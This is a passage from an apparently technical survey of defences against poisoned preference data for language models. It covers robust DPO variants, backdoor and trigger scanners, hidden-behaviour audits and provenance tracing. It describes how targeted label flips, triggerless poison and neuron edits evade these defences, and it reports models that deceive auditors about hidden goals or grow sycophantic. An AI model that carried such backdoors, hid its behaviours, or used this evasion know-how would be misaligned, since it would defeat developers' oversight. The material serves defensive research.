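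In the three-pair browser example from the theory section, pairs 1 and 2 have impact scores of 1.41 and pair 3 has a score of 1, so Trim-K with $K=2$ removes the two pairs that the attacker needed to flip. But those were also the only pairs with any information about the brand, so the trained model ends up neutral towards it, whereas a model trained on the clean data would have disfavoured it.

Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient can move from that of clean DPO, whichever $K$ labels the attacker flips. With $N$ pairs, scores $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge\dots$ in descending order, and $\delta=s_{(K+1)}$ as the highest score left after trimming, the limit is

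$$\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The first fraction accounts for the honest information lost when pairs are removed, and the second accounts for flips among the pairs that remain. Dividing the total by the curvature of the loss gives an upper bound on how far the trained weights can move, as long as training stays within a bounded region.

This formula doesn't prove that trimming helps. Without any defence, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}/N$, which is never larger than the limit for Trim-K. If 10 pairs out of 100 score 1 and the rest score 0.2, the limit is 0.14 with trimming and 0.10 without it. A tighter limit uses the actual bias from discarding pairs, which could be much smaller if the discarded pairs resemble the rest.

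### Results under attack

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from Stanford's SHP, with 30% of the labels flipped. The table shows the KL divergence between a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels and each model trained under attack, measured over 100 candidate answers per prompt, where lower is better. The "penalty" discourages the weights from moving away from their starting values. The last three rows show older methods.

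| Method | Random flips | Flips of the highest-impact pairs | Flips chosen to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
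| DR-DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best in its easiest case, where the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence. This attack chooses flips by direction as well as size, and only 42% of its flips were among the trimmed pairs. Trimming therefore removed 27,768 unflipped pairs and lowered the share of flipped labels only from 30% to 25%.

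Adding the penalty lowered the targeted result to 0.118, but the penalty alone gave 0.130. WDPO, a method designed for preference data that doesn't match the conditions of use, did better than either.

These defences also do some harm when nobody attacks. With clean labels and $K$ still set at 48,000, Trim-K ended 0.018 from the clean model and Soft-Trim-K ended 0.007 from it. The penalty alone did more damage (0.069) than randomly flipping 30% of the labels did to ordinary DPO.

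This drawback matters because 30% is far more poison than most attackers could supply. In smaller tests on three datasets, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, but did worse on all three datasets at 5%. On HH-RLHF, both scored 0.039 at 5%, compared with 0.015 for ordinary DPO (lower is better). Most of the attacks on preference data in earlier sections altered 5% of the pairs or fewer, so at those ratios this defence could easily do more harm than the attack.

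The guarantee also requires $K$ to be at least the true number of flips, which a developer doesn't know. In a test with 20% of the labels flipped, the versions with the penalty beat ordinary DPO at every $K$ the researchers tried, from 0% to 32% of the pairs. Most of their experiments fitted one layer of weights to features from a small frozen text encoder, and none trained a full language model. A test with a small neural network gave similar results, but the guarantee doesn't cover that network.

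### Why corrections for random noise fail

rDPO had the best result in the table for random flips and the worst for targeted ones. If $\ell(z)$ is the DPO loss on the label as given and $\ell(-z)$ is the loss on its reverse, rDPO uses

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z)-\epsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the assumed share of flipped labels. If every label has the same independent chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the errors cancel on average and the clean loss remains.

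Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.3 and a dataset contains 100 similar pairs about browsers. If 30 of them have flipped labels, the correction recovers the loss for 100 honest labels. But an attacker can concentrate the flips on browsers. If 60 of the 100 labels are false, the correction gives the loss for 75 false labels and 25 honest ones, because it treats the minority of labels as the errors.

DR-DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, which it treats as probably mislabelled. But once a model starts to learn the false labels, honest pairs that contradict them also have a high loss, so the method can end up favouring the poisoned pairs.

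More recent losses refine the noise model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate chance of error for each pair, using features such as answer length. This could help against an attacker whose flips follow a pattern that those features capture. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) relies on a good model assigning very low probability to flipped labels, but RankPoison avoids such labels by flipping pairs whose answers are nearly tied.

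### A guarantee against attackers who adapt

Developers who keep collecting feedback face attackers who can watch the model change and adjust their attack. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues calculate an upper limit on what such an attacker can achieve. In their analysis, the model learns from one data point at a time. The attacker supplies each point with probability $\epsilon$, after seeing the model's current weights, and otherwise the point is honest.

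Let $\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)$ be the harm from a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\theta'$ be the weights after the next update. The method looks for a function $\lambda$ and a number $C$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]-\lambda(\theta)+\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)\le C$$

for all possible weights and every point the attacker could send. The average harm in the long run then can't exceed $C$. When the inequality is added up over many updates, the $\lambda$ terms cancel except for the first and last, and their effect on the average shrinks to nothing.

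For example, suppose a site keeps a running score $\theta$ and moves it a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new rating. Ratings run from −1 to 1, honest ones average zero, and the attacker supplies 5% of them. If the harm is the score itself, choosing $\lambda(\theta)=\theta/\eta$ cancels every term except 0.05 times the attacker's rating. So $C$ is 0.05, and no strategy can keep the average score above that.

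The researchers' linear reward model used 30 features of each prompt and answer in the HelpSteer dataset. The model was much more vulnerable to poisoning under some choices of learning rate and regularisation (a penalty on large weights) than under others, so a developer could use the certificates to choose safer settings.

The certificate measures harm as prediction error, so it wouldn't show whether an attacker could promote one brand. It also depends on the assumed value of $\epsilon$. Limits on each account are one way to keep $\epsilon$ low. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks trained on human feedback to future work.

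### Scanning a finished model for triggers

A developer who downloads a model can't inspect its preference data, but can examine the model. In February 2026, Microsoft published a method for finding backdoors in models whose weights are available. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the research behind it. The scanner relies on three observations:

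- Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and can reproduce fragments when prompted with the special markers from their chat format.
- A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much more predictable.
- Parts of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase.

It extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models tested, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. Microsoft notes that backdoors with varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code, are harder to reconstruct.

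Triggers based on a subject are also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model with a Harry Potter backdoor would leak it in free-running text, and only one of 512 samples was related to it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. They succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of techniques and found that some could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

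A trigger scanner compares a model's behaviour with and without a suspicious string, so it cannot detect a change in values that needs no trigger. For example, if a poisoned model recommends one browser to 35% of all users, adding or removing a string does not change that rate.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, confirmed this by running Microsoft's scanner on 18 models that inserted planted content whenever they did a certain task, such as writing verse. The scanner flagged none of them, and their median score was slightly lower than that of clean models. The text it extracted from each of the 18 contained fragments of the planted content, but the scanner searches for strings that change the output.

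### Auditing without a trigger

Sun and colleagues designed an audit for this kind of poison. It compares a fine-tuned model with its base model across 141 tasks and shortlists the three on which their predictions differ most. It then samples answers from both models and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the base model's.

In the main test, the audit named the right task for 45 of 53 models on which the attack had succeeded. In a broader test, it wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. It missed two of the three successful attacks that promoted the word "Birds" in verse, because the base model used that word too. It also missed an attack that rotated among five names for its target.

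These rules would miss a modest change in preferences. If poison raised a browser's share of recommendations from 20% to 35%, its name would already appear in the base model's answers and would appear in well under 60% of the new model's. The poison in these tests also entered through supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to find subtler changes. The team built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or favouring one country, and trained them not to admit to these when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model with different sets of tools, and the most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those learned from demonstrations, so a method that finds a hidden preference learned one way may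 miss the same preference when it comes from poisoned pairs.

### Defences for each level of access

Scans and audits examine only the finished model, so a developer can use them no matter what access the attacker had. Defences applied before or during training depend more on how the poison enters the training data.

| Level of access | What researchers have tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
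| Editing the preference dataset | Quality filters, and separate sources for the reward model | Filters against promotions that look like good answers |
| Relabelling its pairs | Influence scores, Robust DPO and noise corrections | Robust DPO on a full language model |
| Rating a model's answers | Checks on leaderboard votes, and certificates for a linear reward model | Any defence for a language model trained on the ratings |
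| Writing only to a source corpus | Retrieval filters, judged by the answers they let through | Any defence for a model trained on the resulting pairs |

Researchers have therefore not tested any defence for the last two levels, the ones open to the public, all the way to a trained language model. Robust DPO's guarantee could cover forum voters who only reverse existing labels, if $K$ counts every pair they reverse, but it doesn't cover people who post new answers. As an inexpensive first test for ratings, researchers could repeat the *LLM Hypnosis* attack with its 200 ratings spread over several accounts and a limit on each account.

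## Provenance auditing: tracing a preference pair to its sources

When poison gets past the filters, the developer has to work backwards from the trained model to whatever changed it. How far back they get depends mostly on the provenance records they kept while building the preference data, which show where each training example came from and what the developer did to it.

### What a record would hold

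To trace a single preference pair, an auditor would want these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Pair | A fingerprint of the prompt, answers and label, and the dataset version |
| Prompt | Where it came from, when, and which account wrote it |
| Answers | The person or model that wrote each one, with the model's version and instructions |
| Documents | Every page the writer or judge read, with its address, retrieval date, fingerprint and a saved copy |
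| Judgement | Who or what picked the winner and when, or each separate vote with a code for the account |
| Changes | Filters the pair passed, edits to the text, and reversed labels |
| Use | The training runs that included the pair |

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string that a program computes from a text. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, so an auditor can check whether a page still matches the one the developer used. But nobody can recover the text from the string, so the record also needs a saved copy in case the site's owner rewrites the page.

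Storage is not much of an obstacle. Five pages for each of 100,000 pairs, at 10 kilobytes a page, come to 5 gigabytes.

### A worked audit

Suppose a new model recommends one browser to 35% of users who ask for a recommendation, up from 20% in the previous version. The developer built 100,000 preference pairs, 500 of them about browsers, and always marked the answer based on a web search as chosen. As in the earlier calculation, 168 of those answers repeat a planted claim, but nobody knows this yet. All the numbers are invented.

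1. **From the behaviour to a training stage.** The auditor asks the same browser questions of the copies saved after each stage. The rate is 20% after supervised fine-tuning and 34% after preference training, so the pairs are the likely cause.
2. **From the stage to pairs.** A search for the browser's name finds 200 pairs in which only the chosen answer recommends it.
3. **From pairs to documents.** For 168 of the 200, the record lists a page from one of the same four little-known sites. The saved copies make the same claim in similar words.
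4. **From documents to accounts.** All four sites went online in the same week, which suggests a single owner but doesn't prove it. If the pages had been forum posts, the auditor would compare the accounts that wrote them.
5. **Back to the behaviour.** The developer retrains the model without the 168 pairs, and then again without 168 other browser pairs picked at random. If the rate drops towards 20% only in the first run, the suspected pairs caused most of the rise.

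| Step | What it needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A saved model from each stage | The auditor may search the wrong stage's data |
| 2 | The exact dataset used | The auditor may search a file that differs from it |
| 3 | The retrieved pages, with copies | Planted and honest recommendations look alike |
| 4 | The accounts behind posts and votes | One person with many accounts looks like a crowd |
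| 5 | The training settings | A different result may come from different settings |

The first step, which is easy to skip, is to check whether the behavior came from preference data at all. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on open models at successive stages of training. Much of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which often had little or no effect on it. The four most sycophantic datasets used for each model were all for supervised fine-tuning, so an auditor who assumed that the sycophancy came from preference data would have searched the wrong datasets.

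The second step is easy here only because the auditor can search for a brand name. To trace a backdoor, the auditor could instead search for the memorised fragments that Microsoft's scanner extracts from the model.

### Finding the text behind a wrong answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the third step in retrieval systems in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their system, RAGForensics, starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It fetches the five texts closest to the question and uses a language model to judge whether each one pushes towards the reported answer. It sets aside the texts that do, fetches again, and stops once it has at least five that don't.

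Across three attacks and three question sets, RAGForensics missed between 0% and 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 2.7% of the genuine ones. When attackers included the correct answer in their planted texts, the miss rate rose to at most 4.7%. A perplexity filter set to flag none of the genuine texts in a sample missed all the planted texts in five of the nine tests.

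These error rates would look worse in a real audit. The researchers planted five texts per question, so about half of the texts that RAGForensics examined were poisoned. If an auditor checks 10,000 pages and ten are planted, then at a false positive rate of 2.7% the auditor will flag about 270 clean pages along with the ten.

The same group later reported that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the link between the text and the answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, replaced it with RAGOrigin, which averages three scores for each text:

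- how close the text is to the question in the retriever's vector space
- how well a language model can predict the question after reading the text
- how likely the text makes the wrong answer

RAGOrigin then sorts the texts into two groups and treats the higher-scoring group as planted. It produces two groups even when nobody has planted anything, so a separate check has to establish that there was an attack.

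Both systems also rely on the person who reports the error. RAGForensics prompts its judge to ignore whether the reported answer is correct, so if somebody reports a true answer as false, the system will probably flag the genuine pages that support that answer. A company could try to get honest reviews of a rival removed this way. The browser audit has a related problem, because honest reviews and planted pages both push towards recommending the browser. RAGForensics also can't trace attacks that aim for random errors instead of one particular answer.

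### From a behaviour to the pairs that taught it

Most suspicious behaviours don't involve a distinctive term, such as a brand name, that an auditor could search for. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a method for such cases, tested on a fault that no attacker had planted. The fault appeared in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its preference data and intermediate versions. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version began to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused, provided the prompt also contained a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

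The method compares two directions in the model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text. Let $a(x,y)$ be the average activations of the model before DPO as it reads prompt $x$ and answer $y$. Then

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \text{average of } \big[a(x,y_{\text{after}})-a(x,y_{\text{before}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{pair}} = a(x,y_c)-a(x,y_r)$$

where $y_{\text{after}}$ and $y_{\text{before}}$ are the answers that the models after and before DPO give to the same harmful request. A pair is suspicious if its direction, from the rejected answer to the chosen one, closely matches the direction in which the model's behaviour changed.

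Goodfire ranked the 378,000 pairs this way, changed the data and repeated DPO:

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 most suspicious pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

The last result required a record of which model wrote each answer. Part of its advantage may come from removing more data, since four of the 20 models would account for at least 75,000 pairs if all 20 contributed equally. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method related to influence functions and $500 for an AI judge.

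The same method failed on OLMo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs from the dataset of 260,000 didn't lower it.

No individual pair looked wrong. Only 11 contained a user correcting a fact, and in none of those did the model abandon a correct answer. The problem came from which models wrote the answers. In nearly half of the dataset, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on those pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels in all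 of them produced a rate of 0.6%.

Reading pairs one at a time would never have revealed the problem, but grouping them by the model that wrote each answer does. An attacker who publishes a dataset might use the same technique, because every pair would pass inspection. A planted browser claim is probably easier to trace, since it appears openly in a limited number of answers.

### When removing the data doesn't help

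In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee compared tracing methods on supervised fine-tuning data. They mixed 6,000 harmless examples with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave more generally. They then used each method to pick 6,000 examples to remove.

| How the method picks examples | Bad examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
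|---|---|---|
| No removal | | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence estimates | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| A probe trained on examples of the behaviour | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0% |

The last row shows the result that a provenance record makes possible with almost no computation. The AI judge did nearly as well, but risky financial advice is easy to recognise, and half of the data was bad.

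They then tried to remove ordinary habits from a version of OLMo 3, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained such a phrase, yet removing the 10% that each method ranked highest didn't reduce the habit. For most of the seven behaviours, targeted removal worked little better than random removal. They could clearly filter out only the refusal of harmful requests. Goodfire's success also concerned refusals, so refusals may be unusually easy to trace. Rosser and Lee suspect that the other habits already existed in the base model and that almost any chat data brings them out.

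In reinforcement learning, it is also easy to mistake a coincidence for the source of a behavior. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) rewarded a small model for answering a trigger with a nonsense word, then tested whether standard tracing methods could find the responsible attempts. The methods scored more than four times better than chance. But ranking training steps by update size alone, without reference to the nonsense word, matched or beat the best tracing method in two of three runs.

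Retraining gave much clearer evidence. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded attempts cut the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other attempts changed nothing. The last step of the browser audit makes this same comparison. Retraining a frontier model this way would be expensive, so a company might have to repeat only the preference stage or test a smaller model.

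### What existing datasets record

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 44 widely used collections of fine-tuning data, which together contain 1,858 datasets. Legal and AI experts helped to trace each dataset's sources, licence and conditions of use, and the project built a tool that generates a provenance card for each one. The audit found that sites hosting these datasets often omit the licence or give the wrong one. Each card describes a whole dataset, so an auditor could use it to decide whether to accept a supplier, but not to trace a preference pair to a web page.

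The preference datasets in this field vary in how much they keep, and the gaps have practical effects.

| Dataset | Field | Does the dataset hold it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 preference data | Model that wrote each answer | Yes | Goodfire could test the removal of whole models |
| Tülu 3 preference data | Model that wrote each answer | No | Blank and colleagues couldn't calculate how sycophantic the answer-writing models were |
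| RACE-Align | Web material behind the chosen answer | Only in an earlier version | The training file doesn't lead back to any page |
| SHP and WorldPM pairs | Who cast each vote | No | An audit ends at the vote total |

A forum's public data doesn't show which account cast each vote, so a developer can't trace votes to accounts without help. The forum's operator may have this information.

### Valid records of bad data

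A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a certain key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the contents are true. If the owner of the four browser sites had signed every page, each signature would be valid.

An attacker may also control the key or account. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes two attacks on durabletask, a Microsoft software project. On 19 May 2026, attackers used a stolen publishing token to upload three malicious versions to PyPI, the main site for sharing Python packages, within 35 minutes. They bypassed the project's normal build process. On 5 June, somebody used the same contributor's account to add malicious files to the source code.

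The June change was dated March 2020 and described a code edit that it didn't contain. Kurmi also thinks the attacker may have used another person's token and faked the author's name. A provenance record that copies its dates, authors and descriptions from the contributor would have included the false date and description, along with any faked name. The system that receives the data should therefore add its own date and account code.

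A build attestation is a signed statement of which source code and process produced a file. Requiring one could have exposed the May upload, which skipped that process. An attestation offers less protection once an attacker has changed the source code, because a normal build from tampered code still produces a valid attestation.

Attacks like these have continued. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports two malicious releases that stole credentials for Microsoft's cloud and developer services whenever Python started. Both cases involve software, but someone with a data supplier's stolen credentials could replace a preference dataset under the supplier's name. In the same month, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described how poisoned post-training datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding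 agents to run an attacker's code.

Data can also change after an honest supplier hands it over. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) simulated a dishonest service that trains models on its customers' preference pairs. The service uses a classifier to find pairs on a chosen topic and flips their labels. Customers whose data doesn't touch the topic get normal results, so the service appears trustworthy.

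In the experiment, the customer wanted to reduce hate speech, and a quarter of the 6,192 preference pairs concerned it. Flipping the preference in every hate speech pair lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. Language models trained with the poisoned reward models wrote answers that a clean reward model generally scored lower. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 762 million parameters, and a reward model scored the answers, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about larger systems.

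The customer's provenance records would still be accurate in this case, since they describe the data before the flips. Comparing fingerprints from before and after training would help only if the customer could trust the second one, and a dishonest service could return the original file's fingerprint. Customers can test the finished model, or train a small reward model themselves on the original pairs and look for disagreements.

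An attacker may not need to touch the data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) explains how editing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable agent a hidden harmful behaviour. An audit of the training data would not detect this edit, but a fingerprint of the model's weights after each stage would reveal a later change. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can spot such edits.

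### What official texts ask for

None of the main official texts requires a record for each preference pair. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is voluntary guidance. Its definition of data poisoning is broad enough to include preference pairs, and it suggests that publishers of large web datasets release fingerprints so that anyone who downloads the data can check it. This would catch a page that changed after the publisher copied it, but not a page that was false from the start.

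The guidance most relevant to preference data is also voluntary. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on AI data security. They recommend tracking where data comes from, recording that history in a signed, append-only log, and signing datasets and their revisions. They explicitly include data for alignment and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

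The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest data rules cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers of these systems must document where their data came from and how they labelled it, and take appropriate measures against data poisoning. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

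A separate duty to publish a summary of training content began to apply to providers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The Commission's template covers every training stage, including alignment, and requires broad categories of data and a list of the most heavily scraped web domains. Four obscure sites that supplied a few hundred pages would almost certainly not appear on that list.

### Privacy and secrecy

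A record detailed enough to trace ratings to accounts also shows what people asked a chatbot and which answers they liked. Developers can replace each account name with a code derived from a secret key. An auditor could then see that one account gave 40 of the suspicious ratings without learning who owned the account. The text of a prompt may still identify the person, however.

European data protection law also gives people a right to erasure in many circumstances. If a developer deletes a user's ratings and the matching records after training, the model keeps whatever it learned from them, but auditors can no longer trace it to that user. An attacker could request erasure for that reason. Keeping only the account codes and fingerprints might still allow some tracing, if the law allows it.

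Companies have reasons to keep these records private. Competitors could learn from them which models wrote the answers, and attackers could learn which filters a planted text has to pass. A company could show the records to an outside auditor in confidence, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor's conclusion.
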